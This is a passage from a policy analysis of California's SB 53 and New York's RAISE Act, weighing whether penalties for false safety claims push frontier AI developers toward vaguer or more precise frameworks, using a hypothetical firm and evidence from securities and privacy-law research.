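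A developer might also prefer not to test its model. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that sellers may decide against testing a product if they would have to disclose the result. The duty to follow a published framework limits this, but a company that expects a bad result from a particular test can leave that test out of its framework.

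### Checking claims before publishing them

Liability can improve a company's claims even if no customer reads them, because someone at the company has to ask whether the attorney general could disprove a sentence and then look for records that support it.

Larkfield's draft transparency report for a new model states that outside evaluators had 28 days of access, as promised in its framework. A lawyer asks for the access logs and learns that a technical fault delayed the start, so the evaluators had only 19 days. Without the threat of a penalty, the publicity staff might have copied the planned figure from the project schedule. The lawyer's check allows Larkfield to correct the report. It could also lead the company to delay the release and give the evaluators nine more days for testing, because publishing the true figure would reveal that it had broken its framework.

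The review could also make later reports more detailed. Larkfield has to pay to set up reliable records of its tests, but once it has them, verifying another figure costs little. A company that left out numbers because nobody could vouch for them may then be willing to publish them. The same records would support a good-faith defence if a figure turned out to be wrong.

Employees can catch errors that lawyers miss. A coalition that included SB 53's three sponsors made the related argument that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious danger, and that an anonymous reporting channel would make companies more aware of such dangers. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the coalition's letter in April 2025, when the bill was mainly about whistleblowers. The coalition also wanted protection for employees who report false statements about safety practices.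 An engineer who knows that the evaluators had 19 days could use an anonymous channel to challenge the draft before Larkfield publishes it.

This argument needs fewer assumptions than the two about customers, because readers do not have to understand the report, compare it with a rival's or notice what is missing. The company only has to believe that a false statement might be discovered and that checking would be less trouble than the consequences. Given the earlier arithmetic on fines, that is plausible for careless errors, which bring the company little profit. But a company that means to lie will ignore its lawyers' findings or avoid asking for them.

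The checking would probably be more reliable if a named executive had to vouch for the result. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports. Executives who have to sign have a good reason to ask their staff for evidence first. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal included a weaker requirement, that the company certify that it was following its framework. SB 53 requires no such certification and lets each large developer decide who checks its claims and how thoroughly.

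Checking makes a report more accurate, but not necessarily more specific. Once Larkfield's lawyer knows the true figure, the company can print "19 days" or replace the number with "extended access". The duty to summarise outside evaluators' involvement makes it harder to omit the subject, but neither law expressly requires the number of days.

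## The case that liability makes disclosures vaguer

Larkfield's lawyer has a good reason to prefer "extended access" to "19 days". If the access log is wrong, the attorney general can prove that "19 days" is false, but nobody can prove that "extended access" is. This is defensive vagueness, in which a company keeps its wording imprecise so that nobody can later show it to be false.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act may encourage defensive vagueness more than an ordinary ban on lying would, because they also require a large developer to follow its own framework. While a company can check a claim about last month's tests before publishing it, a framework consists largely of promises about future models, and nobody can check in advance whether the company will keep them.

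### Why a vague promise is safer

For every precise promise that Larkfield considers for its framework, it could write a looser sentence on the same subject.

| Precise promise | Looser version | Why a breach is harder to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "We will finish testing at least 30 days before release." | "We will finish testing in good time before release." | There is no date to compare with the test logs |
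| "Outside specialists will test every new model." | "We will involve outside specialists where appropriate." | Larkfield decides when it is appropriate |
| "We will withhold any model that scores above 60 per cent." | "Test results will inform our decision to release a model." | Larkfield can look at the results and still release the model |
| "The safety board must approve every release." | "Senior leaders will oversee every release." | No particular body has to approve anything |

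Larkfield may have honest reasons for choosing the looser versions. The best test for next year's model may not exist yet, and a fixed score could prove far too strict or too lax. But a company that intends to do very little can publish the same sentences, so readers cannot tell the two companies apart.

Each precise promise creates two legal risks. Larkfield might break it, and someone at the company might then falsely claim that Larkfield kept it. The words "where appropriate" reduce both risks, because the state would first have to prove that outside testing was appropriate for that model.

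A precise framework also makes later transparency reports riskier, because they have to summarise the steps the developer took under it. If the framework names twelve tests, readers will notice when a report leaves out one of the results. They can't check for omissions this way if the framework mentions only "a range of tests".

Larkfield could put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. The two laws do not require a developer to follow a policy outside its framework, although lying about that policy could still be a false statement about how the developer manages risk. A court might not accept this separation, because both laws define a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general could therefore argue that the voluntary policy is part of the framework, whatever Larkfield calls it.

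Developers could also put exact figures in private contracts instead of public disclosures. Bradford Newman of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland predicted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that developers and their customers would look closely at contractual promises about a model's safety and at who bears the cost of violations. A bank might then learn exactly how long outside experts tested a model, while the public reads only that the testing was "extensive".

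### Saying nothing outside the required documents

A large developer has to write about catastrophic risk in its framework and transparency reports, but neither law requires its chief executive to discuss the subject in interviews. If the false-statement clause covers interviews, as its wording suggests, any remark about the company's own models carries some legal risk, which the executive can almost entirely avoid by saying nothing.

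When Newsom signed SB 53, a commenter in an online discussion argued that its false-statement clause gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The commenter expected the effect to be worst when a company's staff wanted to contradict prevailing opinion. Another participant replied that the clause was worthwhile if companies also had to publish enough detail, which SB 53 probably required. The commenter conceded that the law as a whole might do more good than harm, but pointed out that the publication requirement does nothing to encourage candour in podcasts and blog posts.

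The concern is reasonable, but researchers can still say a lot under the clause. It does not cover warnings about AI in general, and a sincere opinion such as "I worry that models like ours could cause a disaster within ten years" would be very hard to penalise.

A factual claim such as "our safeguards stopped every attack we tried" is much riskier than an executive's general warning about catastrophe. A cautious press office would delete the claim and keep the warning, so the public would learn less about the company's models.

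### What industry opponents and lawyers have said

The California Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups that joined its letter on SB 53 do not seem to have made this argument. The California Legislature's September 2025 committee analysis quotes much of the letter, and none of the quoted objections concerns the false-statement clause.

The three groups thanked Wiener for amendments that changed "the level of detail" required in frameworks, but still described the bill's requirements as "highly detailed" and wanted the state to penalise only material failures to comply. Their letter modestly supports the vagueness argument, since companies that lobby for less detail evidently expect detail to harm them. But the harm the groups named was the exposure of trade secrets and security information, and they did not mention lawsuits over false claims.

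None of the lawyers Cybersecurity Law Report quoted on New York's law advised developers to write vaguely, though few lawyers would give a reporter that advice. Some of their advice would help a company support its claims better. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn recommended always having an "objectively reasonable narrative" for regulators and the public. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper said a developer must test its products well enough to tell a good story about the results.

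Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises defining terms that California's law leaves undefined, such as "discover", and setting internal procedures for reporting incidents. This would make a company's internal rules more exact without necessarily changing what it publishes.

In the New York article, Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine said the words "foreseeable" and "material" give companies flexibility to exclude risks that they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. A developer that excludes a risk on those grounds does not have to describe it, even vaguely. In the same article, Mohan advised companies to find out what level of disclosure regulators consider acceptable. If regulators accept generic documents, a company that follows this advice has no legal reason to write more.

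### A dated promise against "we test as appropriate"

Suppose Larkfield is deciding whether to write "We will finish our biological-weapons tests at least 30 days before releasing a model" or "We test as appropriate" in its framework. The figures below are invented to show what the choice depends on.

- Customers trust the dated promise more, which is worth an extra $500,000 in profit a year.
- There is a 10 per cent chance each year that Larkfield releases a model without meeting the deadline.
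- If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that the state finds out and proves it.
- Losing a case over the broken promise costs Larkfield $15 million in fines, legal bills and lost customers.
- After a lapse, there is a 25 per cent chance that someone at Larkfield also claims the company met the deadline. If the state proves the lapse, that false claim costs a further $20 million, because customers will treat it as a lie.

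The yearly legal cost of the dated promise is:

chance of a lapse × chance that the state proves it × (cost of the broken promise + chance of a false claim × extra cost of the false claim)

With these figures, the expected legal cost is 0.10 × 0.20 × ($15 million + 0.25 × $20 million), or $400,000. The dated promise is worth $500,000, so Larkfield should make it. The false-statement clause accounts for a quarter of the legal cost and the duty to follow the framework accounts for the rest, so repealing the clause would remove only a small part of the reason to be vague.

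The table changes one assumption at a time. It treats the vague sentence as having no legal cost.

| Change | Yearly legal cost of the dated promise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | Dated promise, by $100,000 |
| Chance of a lapse is 20% | $800,000 | Vague sentence, by $300,000 |
| Chance of proof is 50% | $1 million | Vague sentence, by $500,000 |
| Trust is worth only $100,000 | $400,000 | Vague sentence, by $300,000 |
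| Each violation costs only a $1 million fine | $25,000 | Dated promise, by $475,000 |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the dated promise is the better choice if the chance of a lapse is below 12.5 per cent or the chance of proof is below 25 per cent. A company with reliable internal procedures can therefore promise more than a disorganised one at the same risk, which gives customers some reason to trust precise promises.

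The fine alone is too small to make Larkfield write vaguer disclosures. The argument that liability makes disclosures vaguer and the argument that it makes them more specific both depend on the larger consequences that can follow a violation, such as court orders and lost customers.

Better enforcement can make vagueness more attractive, as the row with a 50 per cent chance of proof shows. The earlier argument that better detection helps honest companies stand out still applies to reports of past work, because an honest company can verify how long it tested its last model. But even an honest company may miss a deadline next year. Better detection should therefore make reports of completed tests more believable and make companies more cautious about promises.

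Customers may also value a promise more if they know the state will enforce it. With a 50 per cent chance of proof, Larkfield should still make the dated promise if the extra trust is worth more than $1 million a year.

A company can also make a promise that is precise but modest. Larkfield could promise to finish its tests at least 10 days before release, even though it normally finishes 30 days before. Suppose this weaker promise reduces the value of customers' trust to $150,000 but cuts the chance of a lapse to 1 per cent. The legal cost falls to $40,000, which leaves a gain of $110,000, slightly more than the $100,000 from the 30-day promise. Liability may therefore lead companies to make precise promises that they can easily keep.

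Larkfield could also keep the 30-day target and promise to publish an explanation within a week of missing it. Missing the target would then break the framework only if Larkfield failed to publish the explanation. This wording gives the public more information than "as appropriate" and leaves the company some flexibility.

### How much detail each state requires

Supporters of the laws can reply that generic wording is itself a violation, because a developer that says almost nothing about its safety practices has not described them. If they are right, vague statements also carry legal risk.

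California's law requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. The word "how" helps the state, because "We use outside specialists where appropriate" does not explain how Larkfield decides when to use them, how it chooses them or what it does with their findings. The committee's September analysis also describes a framework as including the thresholds that the developer "will use", so the committee's staff seem to have expected more than a promise to have thresholds.

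But most of the bill's history favours a lenient reading. The same analysis says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" the developer manages catastrophic risks, which supports the critics' view that a developer could comply by admitting that it does little. The bill encouraged, but did not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best disclosures.

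An earlier version of the bill required more. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (August 2025) lists reproducible assessments, testing procedures for dangerous capabilities and the reasoning behind deployment decisions among the bill's requirements. The final list of ten subjects mentions none of these. A developer could argue that legislators considered asking for more detail and decided against it.

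New York copied California's ten subjects but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. "Handles" refers more clearly to what the company does than California's "approaches", which could cover its general attitude. The legislative findings published by the New York State Senate also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". A statement such as "we test as appropriate" would be hard to describe as detailed, standardised or objective.

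The table gives a likely reading of five possible passages on outside testing. No court has tested any of them.

| Larkfield's passage on outside testing | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Violation | Violation |
| "We use outside specialists where appropriate." | Arguable, with a fair chance of being enough | Probably a violation |
| "We hire outside specialists if a model scores above 40 per cent on our own test." | Enough | Arguable |
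| A page naming the tests, the minimum number of days and how Larkfield chooses the specialists | Enough | Enough |
| "We do not use outside specialists." | Probably enough | Probably enough |

Atleson thought the words "in detail" might not matter, and that frameworks might look the same without them. This is a weak reading of the statute, because courts generally try to give every word some effect. But the frameworks companies publish could easily look the same if nobody enforces the requirement for detail.

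A disclosure can also be detailed without committing the developer to anything. Larkfield could write three pages on how it tested its last model and add that it will "decide on the right approach for each future model". New York's wording probably allows this if the passage describes how Larkfield really handles testing. The passage would still tell the public more than a generic sentence, and the attorney general could sue if Larkfield had misreported the tests.

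Large developers have less room for generic wording in their transparency reports, because both laws require them to summarise the results of their risk assessments. "We found the risks acceptable" states a conclusion but omits the results. But the duty covers only assessments conducted under the developer's own framework, so a company that promised few tests may have few results to summarise.

### The penalty for a document that does not comply

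Both states can fine a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a company cannot avoid the fine by publishing just any document. If a framework does not adequately describe one of the ten subjects, the attorney general can argue that the developer has not published the document the law requires.

A case over a vague framework would be easier for the state than a false-statement case. The state would not have to prove that any sentence was false or that it mattered to readers, and the good-faith exception would not apply. It also would not need a whistleblower, because anyone can read a published framework and see that it is vague.

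It is hard to decide when a framework is too vague to comply, because neither statute defines "compliant" and California's sets no minimum level of detail. A developer could also argue that the state had not given it fair notice of what the law required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out a regulator's indecency findings against two broadcasters for lack of fair notice. A framework that omits a required subject entirely would be an easy first case for a state, but it would be much harder to challenge one that gives every subject a bland paragraph, especially in California.

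Even a small chance of losing such a case could change Larkfield's decision. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of a lapse, the vague sentence was better by $300,000 a year. If losing a case over generic wording would cost $10 million, a 3 per cent yearly chance of losing would cancel that advantage. If the only cost were a $1 million fine, the yearly chance would have to be 30 per cent.

California's attorney general would probably need a court order under the Unfair Competition Law to make Larkfield rewrite the document, because a fine would not force it to. Even if Larkfield had to add a number, it could choose a low one, so enforcing the duty to be specific would not necessarily make its promises more ambitious.

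### The duty to justify changes

If Larkfield replaces "at least 30 days" with "in good time", it has to publish the change and a justification. This makes it more embarrassing to weaken a precise promise.

The duty does not affect a framework that was vague from the start. If Larkfield originally wrote "in good time", it can cut its testing from 30 days to three without changing the text, so it has nothing to publish or justify. The duty may even discourage precision, because a company that expects to change its methods will have less to explain if it describes them vaguely. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster told Cybersecurity Law Report that the 30-day deadline for publishing changes could be "challenging" for companies.

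Neither law sets a standard for how a developer must justify a change. "We have simplified this section" might be enough, even if the change removed every number. But the justification is also a statement about how the developer manages risk. If Larkfield tells the public that it changed a sentence for clarity, but its internal messages show that it wanted to shorten its testing, the false-statement clause could apply to the justification.

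### Redactions

Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold details. A full description of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Both laws deal with this by allowing redactions.

This weakens a common excuse for generic wording. If Larkfield argues that it could not describe its security measures without helping thieves, the attorney general can reply that the company should have written a full description and redacted the sensitive parts. Larkfield would then have had to explain the redactions and keep the full text, and an investigator could have examined both.

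A vague document gives an investigator much less to examine. If Larkfield never writes the detailed version, it has no redactions to make or explain and no unredacted copy to keep. Generic wording can therefore be less trouble than precise wording with redactions, unless a court decides that the generic document does not comply.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to having to justify redactions. They wanted the law to exempt all confidential or proprietary information from disclosure, which would have made it easier to leave out details without telling readers that anything was missing.

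Agarwal expected developers to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports, because frameworks deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity. A heavily redacted framework could be as uninformative to the public as a vague one. But readers would know which sections were missing details, and the state could try to subpoena the full text.

### Who could demand more detail

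New York's new office is best placed to limit generic wording because it can make rules. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, about nine months before the law takes effect. The office could, for example, interpret "in detail" to mean that a framework must name each test, state the score that triggers stronger safeguards and give the minimum time for outside testing. Developers would then know what to include and would find it harder to claim that they had no fair notice.

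Such a rule would have to stay within the statute, which lets developers choose their own thresholds. The office could therefore more easily require Larkfield to publish a threshold than tell it which one to adopt.

Borgia described the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, as "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Mohan expected it to vigorously enforce the clear rules on ownership filings and fees, but was unsure how it would handle less clear standards. The required level of detail will be one of those less clear standards unless the office defines it.

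A strict New York rule could also make the documents that Californians read more detailed. Newman expected the largest developers to design their compliance around the most demanding law. Agarwal said companies usually write a common baseline that covers about 90 per cent of their obligations and then add what particular states require. A developer that did this could put the extra detail in a New York supplement, but the supplement would still be public, so California officials could compare it with the main framework.

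California has no comparable rulemaking power over frameworks. But Ziosi and her co-authors list "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years, so they evidently still considered the question open in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect. They also describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and generic frameworks would produce very little. Without new legislation, the attorney general would have to set the required level of detail mainly by deciding which documents to challenge.

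John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. But Bailey also values transparency laws because they hold developers to their safety commitments, and they can do that only if the commitments are clear enough to enforce.

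On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom recommended that the state go further by setting baseline standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If legislators adopted these recommendations, Larkfield could not replace a required test with "we test as appropriate". It would still choose its own wording for anything it promised beyond the state's minimum, and would have the same reasons to keep that wording vague.

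## Evidence from securities and privacy law

New York's law has not yet taken effect and California's has been in force for less than a year, so researchers have had little chance to measure how either affects AI developers' disclosures. But investors have sued American companies over misleading statements for decades. Congress, state legislatures and courts have repeatedly made those lawsuits easier or harder to bring, and researchers have compared what companies published before and after these changes. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

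### Quantity and precision

Suppose a company expects to earn $1.20 a share next year. It could announce that earnings will grow, that they will be between $1.00 and $1.40, or that they will be $1.20. Each counts as one forecast, but the last is the easiest to prove wrong. If a new law led the company to replace one exact forecast with three announcements that earnings would grow, it would issue three times as many forecasts, but they would be less precise.

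Researchers usually measure quantity by counting forecasts or words. They can measure precision by the width of the range in a forecast, or by how many names, dates and figures a text contains. Many also measure how easy a text is to read, often with the Fog index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs:

Fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

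Readability scores are a poor measure of precision. "Our models are safe" scores 1.6 on the Gunning Fog index, so a young child could read it, but it gives an investigator almost nothing to check.

### Forecasts after the 1995 safe harbor

Congress created the 1995 safe harbor for forecasts because it worried that lawsuits were discouraging companies from making them. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the law passed, significantly more of them forecast their earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose.

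The act applied nationwide, so no similar group of American companies remained under the old rules. The technology boom of the late 1990s could explain part of the increase. But De la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin later found that the increase was larger among companies that had faced a higher risk of a lawsuit before the act, as one would expect if the act caused the increase.

The result supports the argument that liability makes companies more guarded, at least about the future, but it does not show that the extra forecasts were precise. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring most public companies to list their main risks in their annual reports, which gave many of them warnings they could use to protect their forecasts. Companies that had not previously listed risks became more willing to make qualitative statements about the future, according to *How Cautionary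 Language Help Companies Avoid Lawsuits and Encourage Information* (2022), a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Because qualitative statements use words instead of figures, these companies could say more without being more exact.

### Companies that investors had sued

A lawsuit could lead a company to disclose more or less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008) described a change in sued companies' conduct as a potential benefit of securities litigation, besides deterrence. Their full study, published in 2009, compared companies' disclosures before and after they were sued. It covered companies in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. (In a class action, a few investors sue on behalf of many.)

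Rogers and Van Buskirk found no evidence that companies sued over their disclosures went on to increase or improve them. The companies instead gave investors less information, and the researchers concluded that litigation encourages companies to cut the kinds of disclosure they might later be held accountable for. If AI developers react the same way, the company involved in the first SB 53 case could cut what it publishes, down to the legal minimum.

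In *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, the finance researcher Michelle Lowry (2009) accepted that sued companies disclosed less, and less precisely, but questioned the conclusions drawn from this. One problem is that investors tend to sue after a share price has collapsed. A company in that position may stop making forecasts because its business has become hard to predict, whether or not anyone sues it.

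Rogers and Van Buskirk later worked with Sarah Zechman on the tone of disclosures. Companies sued by investors had generally used more optimistic language than companies that were not sued, according to The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012). The researchers suggested that managing tone could be a straightforward way to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A company could follow this advice by removing optimistic adjectives, without adding any facts.

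### When lawsuits became harder to bring

The two best-known attempts to isolate the effect of lawsuits reached opposite conclusions.

#### State limits on derivative suits

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws requiring shareholders to ask the board to sue before filing a derivative suit. Boards usually refuse because the defendants often include most of the directors. *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) compared companies incorporated in states that had passed such a law with companies incorporated elsewhere.

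| Measure | Change after a state limited derivative suits |
|---|---|
| Earnings forecasts | Up 12.13% on the researchers' logarithmic measure, or about 29% in the raw number |
| Length of management's discussion in the annual report | Up 6.67% |
| Voluntary announcements to investors | Up 7.76% |

The forecast result comes from 30,873 yearly observations of companies between 1998 and 2007. A typical company in the sample made a little under one forecast a year, so the increase amounts to about one extra forecast every four years. Companies issued more forecasts of both good and bad news, and their forecasts became more precise. The increases began in the year each law passed and were concentrated among companies in unpredictable industries and those with a higher risk of derivative suits.

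If these results are right, they are the best evidence for the vagueness argument, because precision improved when liability fell. But Bourveau and colleagues also found larger increases at companies whose institutional shareholders were dispersed, and suggested that these shareholders wanted more information once they had lost some of their power to sue. If so, companies were responding partly to shareholder demand, and AI developers may not face similar demand from the public.

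A more serious problem is that the state laws may not have reduced lawsuits. Bourveau and colleagues (2018) relied on an earlier estimate that derivative suits fell by a third. In *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) examined the years from 1996 to 2015 and found no meaningful effect on derivative suits and no evidence that the laws affected voluntary disclosure. If they are right, the 2018 results provide little evidence about liability. The forecast results also depend on only the last five states to adopt the laws, because the forecast data start in 1998.

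#### The Silicon Graphics and Tellabs rulings

In 1999 the federal appeals court that covers California and several other western states ruled in *In re Silicon Graphics* that investors needed stronger allegations to bring a securities fraud case. The US Supreme Court's *Tellabs* decision effectively reversed that ruling in 2007, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*. The risk of a lawsuit for companies based in the region therefore fell after the first ruling and rose after the second.

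Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared companies affected by three legal events that changed the risk of a lawsuit with similar companies that were not affected. Companies made fewer earnings forecasts when they expected a lower risk and more when they expected a higher one. After one ruling, companies in the affected region were 6 per cent less likely to issue any forecast in a year, CFO Dive reported. Three years later they issued an average of 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere. The American Accounting Association, which published the study in its journal, called it arguably the most persuasive evidence to date on whether litigation encourages disclosure.

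Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, also studied companies in the region and found that both the quantity and the quality of their disclosures rose and fell with the likelihood of lawsuits.

These studies are good evidence that liability can increase disclosure, but the collapse in technology shares may have affected their results, because the region includes Silicon Valley and the 1999 ruling came just before the collapse. Comparing similar companies reduces this problem but does not remove it. The effect reversed after lawsuits became easier, which makes a coincidence less likely, although the financial crisis soon followed the 2007 decision.

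Houston and colleagues found the effect mainly in forecasts of bad news. A company that warns investors early may avoid a lawsuit accusing it of hiding a problem, or at least reduce the losses for which investors can sue. When such lawsuits become harder to bring, the company gains less from warning early. The study is therefore much better evidence that liability leads companies to disclose bad news than that it makes them state good news more exactly.

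### Warnings about risk

Annual reports also contain risk factors, which describe what could go wrong with a business. These risk factors resemble a frontier AI framework more closely than earnings forecasts do, because both describe dangers that may never happen.

#### More words, much of it repeated

In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied risk-factor disclosures before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. According to a 2014 working paper on the study, they chose 181 companies with a high risk of a securities lawsuit and 112 with a low risk, and followed their annual reports from 1996 to 2010.

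The median high-risk company wrote 265 words of risk factors in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median for low-risk companies never exceeded 600 words while the warnings were voluntary. It rose sharply after the SEC required them, but usually stayed below half the high-risk median.

The researchers also measured how much of each year's text repeated the previous year's. They divided both texts into three-word sequences and calculated:

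resemblance = sequences that appear in both years ÷ different sequences that appear in either year

Identical texts score 1. The median score was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, while texts by two different companies scored about 0.02 on average. High-risk companies updated their warnings more but still reused much of the text. When the warnings were voluntary, high-risk companies also wrote more readable ones.

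These comparisons are consistent with liability improving disclosure, but the high-risk companies were also larger and growing faster. Nelson and Pritchard adjusted for this but could not rule out every other difference. They learned more by following companies whose risk of a lawsuit changed. When the risk rose, companies added warnings, but the researchers found no evidence that the text became less repetitive or easier to read. When the risk fell, companies kept the extra warnings.

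Longer warnings can be informative even if no sentence in them is very exact. Before 2005, high-risk companies that wrote longer warnings than expected had more volatile share prices over the following year, so the extra text gave investors some information about the danger.

The SEC's requirement led low-risk companies to substantially rewrite their risk factors in 2005, but they soon went back to repeating about as much from year to year as before. AI developers could do the same with the frameworks they must review every year. A framework that barely changes is not necessarily a bad one, but an annual review does not guarantee that the developer has reconsidered it.

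#### What courts and regulators accept

Official guidance tells companies to keep their risk factors concise and specific. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), Cazier, McMullin and Treu asked whether judges and the SEC reward companies that follow it. Their 2018 working paper covers 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge decided whether a company's warnings were good enough to qualify for the 1995 safe harbor. They used software to count references to particular people, organisations, places, dates, times, sums of money and percentages, and compared each company with its closest competitor.

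Judges were more likely to find less specific warnings adequate. Moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of specificity reduced the probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate by 13.7 per cent. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length reduced it by 7.6 per cent.

A general warning can succeed in court because it covers more of the things that might go wrong. Judges who rejected a company's warnings most often did so because the company had left out an important risk. Length can also impress a judge. One who ruled for Motorola noted that the company's risk factors ran to more than eight pages.

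This is useful evidence for the vagueness argument, but it has two important limits. The researchers cautioned that vague wording may not have caused the favourable rulings, since the vaguer warnings could have been better in some way they did not measure. The result also came mainly from the names of people, organisations and places, so it gives much less reason to think that judges penalise figures, and a developer's test results are largely figures.

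The SEC reviews companies' reports and writes to those whose disclosures seem inadequate. In a sample of 33,725 annual observations, companies whose risk factors used more of their industry's standard phrases were slightly less likely to receive a letter about them. The difference was only about 0.5 per cent, so copying competitors gave little protection. A lack of specificity was the most common complaint in 200 letters that researchers read. The SEC asked for an additional risk factor in 57 letters and asked a company to remove one in only seven.

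Companies still commonly copy one another's risk disclosures. In a more recent study, Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard examined warnings about Covid-19 that 3,000 companies filed between 2020 and 2023. They found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures, according to *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a summary by the law firm Allen Matkins. If a state accepts a thin framework from the first AI developer it examines, other developers may copy its level of detail, whereas a public rejection will give them a reason to write more.

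#### Does liability make reports harder to read?

*Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) found that after a Ninth Circuit ruling unexpectedly made lawsuits less likely, companies in the region made their reports significantly more readable than similar companies elsewhere did. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2025) used the 1999 Silicon Graphics ruling and also treated hard-to-read reports as an unintended consequence of litigation risk.

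These results seem to contradict Nelson and Pritchard, who found more readable warnings at high-risk companies. But Nelson and Pritchard studied only the section on risks, where a company needs clear wording to qualify for the safe harbor. In the rest of a report, lawyers may add qualifications that make sentences longer.

Houston and colleagues found that companies issued fewer forecasts when lawsuits became less likely, while Ganguly and colleagues found that company reports became clearer. Reducing liability can therefore make disclosure look worse on one measure and better on another.

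### Privacy policies

A privacy policy resembles a frontier AI framework in that the company largely writes its own rules and can face legal action for misrepresenting what it does. Research on privacy policies is less useful than securities research for isolating the effect of penalties, because it mostly compares kinds of policy or regulation. But it deals more directly with vague wording.

*Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) scores privacy policies by how vague their language is, rather than by length or readability. It compares ordinary policies with two benchmarks to test whether government-mandated notices are less ambiguous than those the market produces. Because the study tested disclosure mandates, it cannot separate the effect of a required format from the effect of a penalty for lying. A state could still use a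 similar score to find the vaguest AI frameworks and decide which to examine first.

A legal duty to be clear does not always produce clear text. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to disclose how they handle personal data. In *Fighting the Fog* (2021), Chen, Fang and colleagues found that businesses interpreted the act's definitions quite differently, which made their policies harder for consumers to understand. SB 53 leaves important terms undefined, so two developers trying to comply could use the same word for different things.

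Claims of compliance appear unreliable even when anyone can check part of them. *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler 2016) examined 249 privacy policies. About 27 per cent claimed to comply with a particular outside guideline, but those policies were generally inconsistent with its requirements. Federal and state laws against deception already applied to such claims. This supports the view that a ban on false statements achieves little without enforcement.

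Ordinary readers also may not reward precise wording. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) showed large samples of Americans short extracts from Facebook's, Yahoo's and Google's policies. Some people read vague wording and others read explicit wording, but the two groups did not differ in whether they thought a user who accepted the policy had allowed the disputed practices. This weakens the theory that customers will push developers to be more specific, though a bank choosing an AI model will probably read more carefully than someone signing up for email.

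### Why the results conflict

The threat of lawsuits affects different kinds of statement differently. Companies can be sued over optimistic forecasts that prove wrong, so reducing liability encourages them to make such forecasts. They can also be sued for hiding bad news, so reducing liability gives them less reason to disclose it early. General warnings are easy to write and may help in court, so companies keep adding them.

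| Type of statement | What the research suggests about greater liability | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic forecast | Fewer forecasts | "We do not expect our next model to reach the danger threshold" |
| Early announcement of bad news | More announcements | Publishing a worrying test result before anyone asks |
| Warning about a risk | Longer warnings, with little sign that they become more exact | A list of possible dangers in a framework |
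| Claim to have followed a set of rules | Little effect where enforcement is weak | "We complied with our framework" |

The benefit that Houston and colleagues found may not carry over well to AI. Investors can sue a company that used reassuring statements to conceal bad news, and a fall in the share price usually alerts them. The AI laws give a developer little incentive to announce worrying results before its next transparency report is due.

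Promises are harder to compare, because a company can miss an honest forecast without violating securities law, but a developer that breaks an honest promise in its framework violates SB 53. The research on forecasts may therefore understate how much the AI laws discourage precise promises. It also provides little evidence about reports of completed work, such as the number of hours testers spent on a model.

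### How far the comparison holds

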